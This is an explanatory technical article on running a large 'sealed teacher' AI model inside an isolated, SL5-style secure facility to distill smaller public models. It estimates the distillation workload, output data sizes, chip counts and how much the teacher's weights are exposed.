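# Running a sealed teacher model to train smaller ones: the size of the workload and the exposure of the weights

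## What is a sealed teacher, and why does it still have to run?

A sealed teacher is a large AI model that its developer keeps in an isolated facility and uses to train smaller models. The developer releases the smaller models to the public, but nobody outside the company can query the large one. A developer might choose this if it expected a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its best model, and would rather give up selling that model than risk losing it. Training the smaller models takes a lot of output from the large one, so the large one has to keep running, using machines and staff, for as long as that work goes on.

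### Weights, tokens, teachers and students

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters, which training adjusts in many small steps until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights, knows the model's basic design and has enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. For someone who already had the weights, running such a model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. These figures are from 2024, but the gap between training and running costs is still the reason to steal a model instead of training one.

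A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. RAND's rule of thumb is four tokens for every three words. Inference means running a finished model. At each step, the model computes a score for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Every step uses the weights, so the machines that run the model need them in memory.

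Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines distillation as training a less capable model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. For example, a developer gives the teacher a mathematics problem, keeps its worked solution, and trains the student to predict that solution token by token. Text that a model has written or rewritten for use in training is called synthetic data. A teacher can also supply other things, such as grades for a student's answers. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the leading developers routinely distill their own models into smaller and cheaper versions for customers. A sealed teacher is used in the same way, but its developer never puts the teacher itself on sale.

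### The case for sealing the largest model

Stealing a model's weights requires some kind of access to a place where they are kept. Serving a model to the public creates more of those places, because one group of chips cannot answer everyone who uses a popular model. The operator therefore runs many copies, often in several data centres and sometimes on a cloud company's machines. Each copy is a complete set of weights behind software that accepts requests from the internet.

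Customers expect a commercial model to be online at all hours, usually through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which outside software sends requests to the model. RAND treated this expectation as a basic constraint, since it limits how far a developer can isolate the model. Serving the public also makes it harder to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems. RAND wanted developers to do this even at a fairly modest level of security, because many other protections depend on it.

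They considered five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal deployment for the company's own use, public deployment through an API, and deployment on another organisation's premises. Sealing removes the last two but leaves the first three, and running the teacher to make training material for students is a form of internal deployment. The proposal therefore makes the problem much smaller but doesn't change its nature, because machines still hold the weights in memory and people still look after those machines.

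The obvious cost of sealing a teacher is the revenue it would have earned from customers, who instead get a student that is probably worse. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect that as AI comes close to automating AI research, a frontier model's value will come increasingly from its use inside the company rather than from what customers pay for it. If they are right, withholding the best model will cost the developer less as the model becomes more worth stealing. Holding back a strong model already happens, at least on a small scale. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that Anthropic had no plans to release a model that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation.

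The proposal leaves the students exposed by design. They run on public servers, so a capable thief can probably steal them, and they have some of the teacher's capabilities. Sealing the teacher makes sense only if losing those capabilities is much less dangerous than losing the teacher.

### RAND's five security levels

How strong would the seal have to be? RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted defences by the attacker they should stop:

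- **Security Level 1 (SL1)** should stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks.
- **SL2** should stop most professional but opportunistic attempts, such as a capable hacker group working on a low-priority target.
- **SL3** should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees and industrial spies.
- **SL4** should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, of the kind that the top states can carry out more than 100 times a year.
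- **SL5** should stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

SL5 is the level for a developer worried about determined theft by a major state. RAND defines it cautiously, as a system for which one "could plausibly" claim that it stops such an attacker. The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously slow down the most capable ones. SL5 is therefore best read as a design target, since nobody has shown in practice that meeting it keeps a major state out.

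No one had such a facility when these sources were written. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach and thought that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force likewise wrote in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that frontier developers' best practices at the time fell short of SL5, and that without a change of course, AI would likely be automating AI research before anyone reached SL5.

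Under RAND's description of SL5, the weights belong in a setup with no network connection to the outside world, "except for production use". RAND had no ready way to run a public product under full isolation and called for research into one, suggesting specialised devices modelled on hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant boxes that use a secret key without revealing it. A sealed teacher doesn't need the exception for a public product, because customers use the student instead.

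### The layout in the SL5 Standard

The most detailed public plan for such a facility comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security staff from frontier developers. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the first draft of its standard, version 0.1, dated March 2026 and posted online in May. They planned for an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They focused on measures with long lead times, such as buildings and chips, so that a developer could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of deciding to.

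The plan has an outer and an inner boundary. The outer one surrounds the SL5 Network, where the developer builds, trains and internally uses its models. The network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any external network, and it contains nothing the public can reach. It can cover several sites, including offices, if each site meets the physical requirements and encrypted links join them.

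The SL5 Network contains one or more Weight Enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks that hold the protected weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Training, inference, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and research into a model's internal workings all count as direct access, so they happen in an enclave. The rules there are much stricter than on the surrounding network. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run, and programmers may not work interactively. Each enclave is in a single building, and no network links one enclave directly to another. A physical limit caps how much data can leave an enclave.

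Work that does not need the protected weights stays outside the enclaves, on the rest of the SL5 Network. This includes most research experiments and running less sensitive models. Staff and software there can still use a protected model without access to its weights by sending requests across the enclave boundary, much as a customer would use an online service.

Under this plan, the sealed teacher goes in an enclave. A developer could train a student on the wider SL5 Network, since the training software requires the teacher's outputs but not its weights. However, the public cannot reach anything on that network, so the weights of a public student have to cross the outer boundary and go to ordinary servers.

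Thiergart and colleagues reserve the enclaves for "covered models", those that pass a certain capability threshold. The developer sets that threshold, and so decides which smaller models may run outside. Distillation tries to get as much capability as possible into the smaller model. If it works too well, the student passes the threshold and has to stay in the enclave with its teacher. The proposal needs a student that is enough weaker than its teacher to be safe to expose, but still capable enough to be worth selling. Nobody can promise in advance that a given pair of models will meet both conditions.

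### Why the teacher cannot stay in storage

A model can be offline in two senses. A model on an air-gapped network has no connection to the internet, but it can still run all day. A model stored as an encrypted file on drives in a vault is offline in a much stronger sense. Several custodians can each hold part of the key, and no program needs to open the file.

Everything the student learns from the teacher comes from text, grades or probabilities computed with the teacher's weights. The developer therefore has to load the weights onto working chips and keep them there until the job is finished. This is clearly less safe than storage, because computation needs the weights in readable form. For that reason, Thiergart and colleagues single out the chips' processing cores and memory as attractive targets for physical attack.

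If the student learns only from a fixed collection of text, the developer can run the teacher in one intense stretch, save everything it produces, and lock the weights away before the student's training starts, which ends their exposure. In some other methods, the teacher scores text that the student has only just written, so both models have to run at the same time. Developers also rarely stop at one student. They may have to take the weights out again to train a new version, fix a weakness found after release, or teach a skill that the first collection left out.

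Nevo wants the US government to fund small pilot facilities close to what a sealed teacher needs, though for other uses. They would handle inference but not pretraining, the long first phase of training that takes the most computing. One suggested use is to house models in an emergency, if they turn out after training to be critical to protect. A teacher could be moved into such a facility once its training was over, but the seal would not protect against the use of any copy taken before the move.

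### Workload, exposure and a running example

The value of sealing a teacher therefore depends on the workload and the exposure it creates. The workload is the amount of teacher inference a student needs, measured in tokens, chips and running time. The exposure includes the ways this work could let someone reach the weights, and what the outputs would reveal if stolen. A teacher that runs on one rack for a week is nearly as secure as one locked in a vault. If it needs thousands of chips all year, the sealed facility starts to resemble an ordinary production data centre with stronger perimeter security, and the developer loses much of the protection it gave up customers to get.

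Developers publish little about the size of their best models, so calculations need an invented case. Suppose a hypothetical developer has this pair:

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 trillion | 200 billion |
| Parameters active for each token | 200 billion | 20 billion |
| Size of the weights, at one byte per parameter | 2 TB | 200 GB |
| Tokens in the student's training | – | 10 trillion |

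The second row reflects a common design, the mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the model. The computing per token depends largely on the active parameters, so this teacher takes roughly ten times as much computing per token as this student. All 2 trillion parameters still have to be in memory, because different tokens use different parts. The student's 10 trillion training tokens come to about 7.5 trillion words by RAND's rule of thumb, and the teacher might write all, some or none of them.

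The sizes are invented but plausible. In 2024, RAND estimated that frontier models were terabytes in size and expected them to grow substantially. Two terabytes is far too much to send unnoticed over a low-bandwidth connection, but it fits on a pocket-sized drive.

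## What does the teacher produce for its students?

A developer can take five kinds of output from a sealed teacher: text written from prompts, rewritten versions of existing text, grades for answers, next-token probabilities on existing text, and scores on text that the student has just written. The choice affects how long the teacher runs, how much data leaves the enclave, and whether the weights can return to storage before the student's training begins. Much of the difference in running time comes from whether the teacher writes text or only reads it.

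### Why reading is cheaper than writing

A logit is the score that a model gives to one possible next token, and its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "tea", "coffee" and "gravel", and the text is "She drank a cup of". If the teacher's logits are 4.09, 3.66 and 0, the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. A temperature of 2 brings the probabilities closer together and raises that of "gravel" to about 0.07. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10 and got the best students at 1, so the formulas below leave the temperature out.

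The model computes a full set of logits at every position in a text. If the text already exists, the chips can process all its tokens in parallel and compute in one pass how probable each token was, given the ones before it. This is called scoring, or prefill. Generating text, or decode, has to go one token at a time, because the model can't compute the logits for token 501 until the software has picked token 500.

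Generating a token takes about as much arithmetic as scoring one, but far more traffic between the chips and their memory. When a model scores a text, one fetch of the weights serves thousands of tokens, whereas generating a single text requires a fetch for every token. Operators therefore generate many texts at once so that each fetch serves all of them, which *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares to filling many orders with one warehouse trip. This only partly solves the problem, because each text has its own store of intermediate results, the key-value cache, which the chips must reread at every step.

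*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives an example of generation with 64 texts in a batch. The chip did about 11 arithmetic operations for each byte fetched from memory, but could have done 74 in the time a byte takes to arrive. Even with memory traffic at 80% of its maximum, the arithmetic units would run at only 12% of theirs. Scoring keeps those units much busier. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) report that scoring typically has 3 to 10 times the throughput of generation. A teacher that only scores can therefore process the same number of tokens with fewer chips or in less time.

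### Text and grades

When the teacher writes from prompts, it has to generate every token of the answer, often with a long stretch of reasoning first. The student's training on that text minimises the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $q(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's token $y_t$ given the tokens before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens. If the teacher's token is "tea" and the student assigns it a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.11.

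This loss uses only the token the teacher wrote and ignores the probabilities the teacher gave to other tokens, so the student can't learn from one example that "coffee" was also a good answer. It learns this over many examples, because the teacher writes "coffee" 39% of the time. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from an AI company, therefore treats sampled text as an unbiased estimate of the teacher's full distribution. A developer who wants the student to learn more from each token can save the teacher's probabilities during generation, since the teacher computes them anyway.

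Rewriting works almost the same way. The teacher receives an existing document and an instruction, such as to turn a messy web page into a clear explanation or a set of questions and answers. It processes the document in one pass and then generates the new version, which the student trains on with the same cross-entropy loss. Much of the content comes from the document, but the teacher must still generate every token of the new version, so rewriting a page takes much longer than scoring it.

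When the teacher grades, its input is a question with one or more answers, often with a marking guide. Its output is a number, or a preference label recording which of two answers is better. Nearly all the work is reading if the teacher gives only a verdict, but it shifts to generating text if the teacher writes out its reasoning first. The Chinese developer DeepSeek moved in this direction for tasks that software cannot check automatically. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a "generative reward model" that evaluates answers against written criteria. DeepSeek had the model in training do the grading itself, but a sealed teacher could do the same job.

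Grades provide very little information for the compute they take. Each grade is a single verdict on an answer that may run to thousands of tokens, and it doesn't show where the answer went wrong.

### Probabilities on existing text

The teacher can also score existing text, such as web pages or computer code. It makes one pass over the text and outputs next-token probabilities at every position. Where a page has the word "tea", ordinary training pushes the student towards "tea" alone. With the teacher's probabilities, the student also learns that "coffee" was plausible and "gravel" was not.

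The usual loss here is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities $q$ are from the teacher's probabilities $p$:

$$D(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The loss is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Each token is weighted by the teacher's probability for it, so the loss is large when the student assigns a low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher.

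Sometimes the teacher needs more training before its probabilities help the student much. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) used an openly available 8-billion-parameter teacher on web text it had not been trained on. The student's loss was 2.98, only slightly better than the 2.99 it reached without a teacher. After the researchers trained the teacher on 50 billion tokens of similar text, the student's loss was 2.96. A sealed teacher that needed this adjustment would have to be trained further inside the enclave before scoring could start.

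### Scores on the student's own text

A student that learns only from the teacher's text, or from existing text, never practises recovering from its own mistakes. An early error that the teacher would not make puts the student in a situation unlike anything in its training, and further errors follow. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text. The teacher then scores every token in one pass, and training raises or lowers the student's probability for each token depending on how it compares with the teacher's.

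In an example from Thinking Machines, the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and missed that the ice would melt. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misleading steps, but not the wrong final answer, because that was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it. A grade would have marked the whole response wrong without locating the mistake.

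On-policy distillation normally uses the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two models:

$$D(q \parallel p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Now each token counts in proportion to the student's probability for it. The example below compares the teacher with two possible students, one too narrow and one too loose.

| | "tea" | "coffee" | "gravel" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
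| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Narrow student | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Loose student | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

For the loose student, the calculations with natural logarithms are:

$$D(p \parallel q) = 0.60\ln\tfrac{0.60}{0.50} + 0.39\ln\tfrac{0.39}{0.30} + 0.01\ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.20} = 0.109 + 0.102 - 0.030 \approx 0.18$$

$$D(q \parallel p) = 0.50\ln\tfrac{0.50}{0.60} + 0.30\ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.39} + 0.20\ln\tfrac{0.20}{0.01} = -0.091 - 0.079 + 0.599 \approx 0.43$$

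The loose student gives "gravel" a probability of 0.20, while the teacher gives it 0.01. Forward KL weights this mistake by the teacher's probability, so it hardly matters. Reverse KL weights it by the student's probability, so it makes up most of the total. The narrow student gives "coffee" almost no probability, which forward KL penalises heavily and reverse KL doesn't. Forward KL therefore trains a student to cover everything the teacher might write, and reverse KL trains it to avoid writing things the teacher wouldn't.

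Training can also estimate reverse KL from just the token the student wrote, so the teacher has to return only one number per token. The software takes the log of the teacher's probability for that token and subtracts the log of the student's. For the narrow student, this gives −0.41 for "tea", +1.47 for "coffee" and 0 for "gravel", so training makes "tea" less likely and "coffee" more likely. The average over what the student writes is −0.23, which is the reverse KL with its sign flipped. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) describes this single-token approach as the lightest and most commonly used version of the method.

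The estimate is right on average but noisy. DeepSeek's engineers found that the noise often made training unstable, so they compared the two models over the whole vocabulary instead.

On existing text, forward KL has done clearly better than reverse KL. Busbridge and colleagues measured a student loss of 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. In a similar test, Anshumann and colleagues measured 2.75 with forward KL and 3.37 with reverse KL, which was worse than the 2.81 of a student trained without a teacher.

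On-policy distillation does not replace the other outputs, because it only gives a student feedback on what it already writes. Thinking Machines first trained an 8-billion-parameter student on 400,000 prompts with answers from a larger model, which brought it to 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%, with far less computing than the company estimated it would take to reach that score by training on more written answers. A developer following this recipe needs the teacher to write answers first and to score the student's answers later.

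### Keeping only some of the probabilities

Current models have vocabularies of 100,000 to 260,000 tokens. With 200,000 tokens and two bytes for each probability, the teacher's output for a single position takes 400,000 bytes, nearly all of it for tokens that have almost no chance of coming next. The standard shortcut, known as top-k, keeps only the probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens.

Researchers still disagree about how much this harms the student. Anshumann and colleagues trained students of 300 million parameters, which reached a loss of 2.81 with no teacher and 2.75 with the teacher's full probabilities. Keeping only the 12 most likely tokens gave 2.87, worse than with no teacher. Keeping the top 50 gave 2.80, and the top 300 gave 2.76. When few tokens are kept, the training target gives all other tokens zero probability, so the student becomes overconfident about the ones that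 remain.

Their alternative was to draw tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities and store how often each one came up. Rare tokens then appear occasionally, in the right proportion, instead of never. With about 12 different tokens stored per position, the student reached 2.75, the same as with the full probabilities. The result roughly held for a 3-billion-parameter student trained on 100 billion tokens, where random draws gave 2.35, the full probabilities gave 2.34 and the top 12 tokens gave 2.50.

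Top-k looks better in other experiments. Busbridge and colleagues found that keeping 128 tokens raised the loss by 0.11, but giving 30% of the weight to the actual next token in the text removed nearly all of that increase. Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, stored the top 100 tokens and got almost the same training loss as with a live teacher, while each training step ran about 29% faster. Their student began as a compact model derived from the teacher, which may have made distillation easier.

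Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) proved in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* that the common form of top-k cannot teach a student how much total probability to give the kept tokens. Training software usually rescales the kept probabilities to add up to one and compares only those. Suppose it keeps "tea" and "coffee" from the example. A student that gives "tea" 0.30, "coffee" 0.195 and "gravel" 0.505 has the same ratio between the two drinks as the teacher, so its loss is zero, although it would write "gravel" half the time. Adding ordinary training on the real next token limits this problem but didn't remove it in their tests.

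On existing text, shortening the teacher's list of likely next tokens made students modestly worse. A student's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 12.15 with the top 256 tokens and 11.66 with the full list. With the top 1,024, the shortened list did slightly better than the full one for two of the five teachers tested. Shortened lists did much worse on student-written text. Where the teacher was unsure what came next, a student trained on the top 100 tokens ended with a divergence from the teacher of 4.03, against 0.59 with the full vocabulary. Where the teacher was confident, the figures were 0.45 and 0.42.

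So a few dozen random draws, or a few hundred top probabilities combined with the real next token, look good enough for existing text. But the evidence comes from students with about 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the student in the running example has 200 billion.

The teacher's logits can also be recovered exactly from its final hidden state, a much shorter list of numbers, by multiplying it by a large output matrix. Storing the hidden state instead therefore saves space. For the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, Khanbayov and Kurban count 8,192 bytes per position for the hidden state and 303,872 for all the logits. *DeepSeek-V4* describes storing hidden states and rebuilding the logits during the student's training, because the full set of logits was too much even for disk storage.

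This works poorly for a sealed teacher, because the output matrix is part of the teacher's weights. If the student trains outside the enclave, the matrix has to leave the enclave too. If we assume a hidden state of 10,000 numbers for the running example, the matrix would contain 2 billion parameters. That is only 0.1% of the teacher, but a sealed teacher is supposed to keep all its weights inside.

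### Storing the output

A developer can train several students from one stored set of teacher outputs, which can be written text, rewritten text, labels on a fixed set of answers or probabilities on existing text. To use stored probabilities, the student must have the same vocabulary as the teacher and see each token after the same preceding text. When Anshumann and colleagues shuffled the documents differently for the teacher and the student, stored probabilities captured 90% of the benefit of a live teacher, down from 96%.

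The teacher has to run alongside the student's training to provide on-policy scores or grade the student's latest answers. The top-k version of reverse KL also depends on the student to select tokens. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains that it keeps the tokens the student rates highest, rather than the teacher's top choices. The developer therefore can't choose them in advance. LMSYS (2026), a research organisation, describes a typical arrangement in which a teacher runs as a service and scores the student's text throughout training. With a sealed teacher, either data must regularly cross the enclave boundary or the student must train inside the enclave.

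The outputs also differ greatly in size. Eighteen bits can identify any token in a vocabulary of 200,000, so plain text takes 2.25 bytes per token, or about 2 with light compression. For 12 random draws, each entry takes 3 bytes, with 18 bits for the token and 6 for a count of up to 50. For a top-256 list, each entry takes 4 bytes, with 18 bits for the token and 14 for its probability, so the list takes 1,024 bytes. Khanbayov and Kurban allow 6 bytes per entry, which would bring the list to 1,536 bytes. Over the student's 10 trillion tokens, the output would range from about 20 terabytes for text to 4 exabytes for full probabilities.

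| Output | Arithmetic | Bytes per training token | Can the developer store it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 1 byte for an answer of 1,000 tokens | 0.001 | Only for a fixed set of answers |
| Text, written or rewritten | 2.25 bytes, lightly compressed | about 2 | Yes |
| Score for the student's own token | one 2-byte number | 2 | No |
| 12 randomly drawn tokens with counts | 12 × 3 | 36 | Yes, on existing text |
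| Top 256 probabilities with token numbers | 256 × 4 | about 1,000 | Yes, on existing text |
| Hidden state of 10,000 numbers | 10,000 × 2 | 20,000 | Yes, on existing text |
| Probabilities for the full vocabulary | 200,000 × 2 | 400,000 | In principle, but the volume is impractical |

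## How much computing does teacher inference take?

In the running example, scoring all 10 trillion of the student's training tokens with the sealed teacher would take roughly 1,500 chips running for a month, about three times as much computing as training the student. Having the teacher write that much text could take several times more. Most distillation jobs are probably far smaller. Producing a dataset for the last stage of training might take a single rack a few days.

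### Counting the operations

When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass over $D$ tokens by a model with $N$ active parameters therefore takes about $2ND$ operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much arithmetic again, for a total of $6ND$. If the teacher processes every token that the student trains on, then

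$$\frac{\text{teacher inference}}{\text{student training}} = \frac{2N_T D}{6N_S D} = \frac{N_T}{3N_S}$$

The number of tokens cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the sizes of the two models. In the running example, the teacher has 200 billion active parameters and the student has 20 billion:

$$2 \times (2\times10^{11}) \times 10^{13} = 4\times10^{24} \qquad 6 \times (2\times10^{10}) \times 10^{13} = 1.2\times10^{24}$$

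The ratio is 3.3. The same $4\times10^{24}$ operations would be enough to train the teacher itself on another 3.3 trillion tokens.

This count leaves out most of the computing for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more computing as the text gets longer. Busbridge and colleagues used a more exact formula because attention is a large share of the computing in small models with long contexts. For a teacher this big, the error should be minor on texts of a few thousand tokens.

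### From operations to chips

Suppose each AI chip, or accelerator, does $10^{15}$ useful operations per second. Scoring then takes

$$\frac{4\times10^{24}}{10^{15}\times 86{,}400} \approx 46{,}000 \text{ chip-days}$$

or about 1,500 chips for 30 days. At the same speed, training the student would occupy about 460 chips for the month. If writing is 3 to 10 times slower than scoring, the range that Rinberg and colleagues reported, the teacher would need between 4,600 and 15,000 chips to write all 10 trillion tokens in that time.

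To check whether $10^{15}$ is realistic, the table below converts published speeds into useful operations per second, then into the number of chips that would process 10 trillion tokens with the example teacher in 30 days. Most of the speeds come from MLPerf, a set of public tests that the industry consortium MLCommons runs. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists the September 2026 results, and earlier NVIDIA posts cover 2025 and April 2026. The separate figures for reading and writing are from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025). DeepSeek-R1, the model in most of these tests, has about 37 billion active parameters.

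| Chip | Model and task | Tokens per second per chip | Useful operations per second | Chips for the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (2025) | DeepSeek-R1, writing | 1,253 | 0.09 × 10¹⁵ | 17,000 |
| GB300 (April 2026) | Llama 3.1 405B, writing | 271 | 0.22 × 10¹⁵ | 7,000 |
| GB300 (September 2026) | DeepSeek-R1, writing | 9,393 | 0.70 × 10¹⁵ | 2,200 |
| GB200 (2025) | DeepSeek-R1, writing only | 13,386 | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 1,600 |
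| Vera Rubin (September 2026, preview) | DeepSeek-R1, writing | 16,435 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1,300 |
| GB200 (2025) | DeepSeek-R1, reading only | 26,156 | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 800 |

For scoring, $10^{15}$ looks cautious by a factor of about two. For writing, the assumed range of 4,600 to 15,000 chips is too pessimistic if the texts are short and the chips are new. In the LMSYS test, which used inputs of 2,000 tokens, writing was slower than reading by only a factor of two. The range fits older chips better, and it also fits Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. Part of that model's low score comes from the long documents in its test, which the chips must read before they write.

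A test on a model closer to the teacher's size gives a similar result. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion active) ran at about 10,000 tokens per second per GB300, which is again about $10^{15}$ operations per second. However, the model read eight tokens for every one it wrote, and the reported speed probably counts both.

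A sealed facility would probably run somewhat below these speeds. Vendors tune their systems for benchmarks, and most of the fastest results store much of the model at about half a byte per parameter, while the example allows a full byte. LMSYS measured speeds about 30% lower with most of the weights stored at one byte each. New software releases made the same GB300 chips 68% faster on DeepSeek-R1 between two rounds of tests six months apart, but an enclave that admits only tested and signed code would get such improvements late. Adding racks loses little efficiency, though. According to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, four racks with 288 chips in total kept 99% of the efficiency of one.

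The cost is modest for a frontier developer. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running a GB300 costs $2.65 an hour, so scoring 10 trillion tokens would cost about $3 million and writing them $9 million to $29 million. A building that meets SL5 would cost more per chip, but chip costs are still unlikely to be the deciding factor. The main security concern is that thousands of chips would need access to the teacher for a month.

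### What raises and lowers the total

Few students learn only from what their teacher writes, and few teachers write only what the student sees. For each student, the operations that the teacher spends on writing are roughly

$$2N_T D \times \frac{f\,r}{a\,k}$$

Here $f$ is the share of the student's training tokens that the teacher wrote, $a$ is the share of the teacher's answers that the developer keeps, $r$ is the number of tokens the teacher writes for each token that remains in a kept answer, and $k$ is the number of students that share the result. The values below are invented, and each row adds one change to the row above.

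| | Tokens the teacher writes, per student | Chips for 30 days, per student |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher writes all the training data | 10 trillion | 4,600–15,000 |
| It writes only a tenth of the data ($f = 0.1$) | 1 trillion | 460–1,500 |
| The developer keeps one answer in four ($a = 0.25$) | 4 trillion | 1,900–6,200 |
| Each kept token needs three tokens of reasoning that the developer removes ($r = 4$) | 16 trillion | 7,400–25,000 |
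| Four students share the dataset ($k = 4$) | 4 trillion | 1,900–6,200 |

Developers commonly discard answers in mathematics and programming, where they can have the teacher try a problem several times and keep only the solutions that pass a check. A hard problem might need dozens of attempts, so $a$ could be much lower than a quarter.

Long reasoning takes more chip time than the formula suggests, because each token also takes longer to generate. The key-value cache grows with the text, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a bigger batch doesn't remove the resulting memory bottleneck. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026), requests with 128,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output ran at no more than 226 tokens per second per chip. The older GB200 reached 13,386 with inputs of 2,000 tokens. This comparison somewhat overstates the slowdown,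 since reading such long inputs takes a lot of computing and a typical reasoning trace is much shorter than 128,000 tokens. But a developer who wants long traces should plan for speeds at the slow end of the range.

Reusing the teacher's outputs reduces the amount of inference needed. Scoring the 10 trillion tokens once for four students takes $10^{24}$ operations per student, slightly less than training each student takes. Ryskulov and colleagues used one stored set of probabilities for tens of experiments. Developers can also train a student on the same text more than once. Busbridge and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeating a dataset up to four times did almost no harm in ordinary training, though that work didn't cover distillation.

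Reusing the teacher's output saves computing only if the developer stored what the student's training needs. If training compares the two models' probabilities but the developer saved only the teacher's text, each training step needs a new pass through the teacher, as *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) points out. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes variants of on-policy distillation that avoid running the teacher during training by storing its scores for recorded text. The student then learns from that recorded text instead of from what it would write now.

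### When distillation beats ordinary training

The computing used to run the teacher could instead train the student for longer on plain text. Scoring and student training together take $5.2\times10^{24}$ operations, enough to train the example student on 43 trillion tokens without a teacher. The resulting student might be better or worse than one trained with the teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues ran the largest controlled study of this trade-off. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In some experiments they fixed the teacher and varied the student's size and training, and in others they fixed the student and varied the teacher's size and training within a set budget. They also paired ten teachers with students of five sizes and trained the students for different lengths of time. The students learned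 only from the teacher's probabilities on existing text.

Their cost formula has two switches, $s$ and $t$. With the simple operation counts used above, it is

$$C \approx 6N_S D_S + 2N_T\,(s\,D_S + 3t\,D_T)$$

$D_S$ and $D_T$ are the numbers of tokens used to train the student and the teacher. The project's total includes the computing for the teacher's scoring when $s$ is 1 and for the teacher's training when $t$ is 1. The totals in this table assume that the example teacher trained on 20 trillion tokens.

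| What the project pays for | When this applies | Total operations in the example | Student's loss compared with ordinary training on the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student training only | The teacher's probabilities are already in storage | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Lower, up to a budget that grows with the student |
| Student training and scoring | The teacher exists but has to score the text | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | Often lower, up to such a budget |
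| Student and teacher training | A new teacher's stored probabilities serve many students | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Higher, or about equal at very large budgets |
| All three | A new teacher serves one student | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | Higher, or about equal at very large budgets |

Distillation is better than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only within a limited budget, because ordinary training always catches up with enough data or computing. A sealed teacher meets the first condition if the company uses it internally for research or coding. If the company trained it only to produce one public student, it would have done better to train that student directly, at least by this measure.

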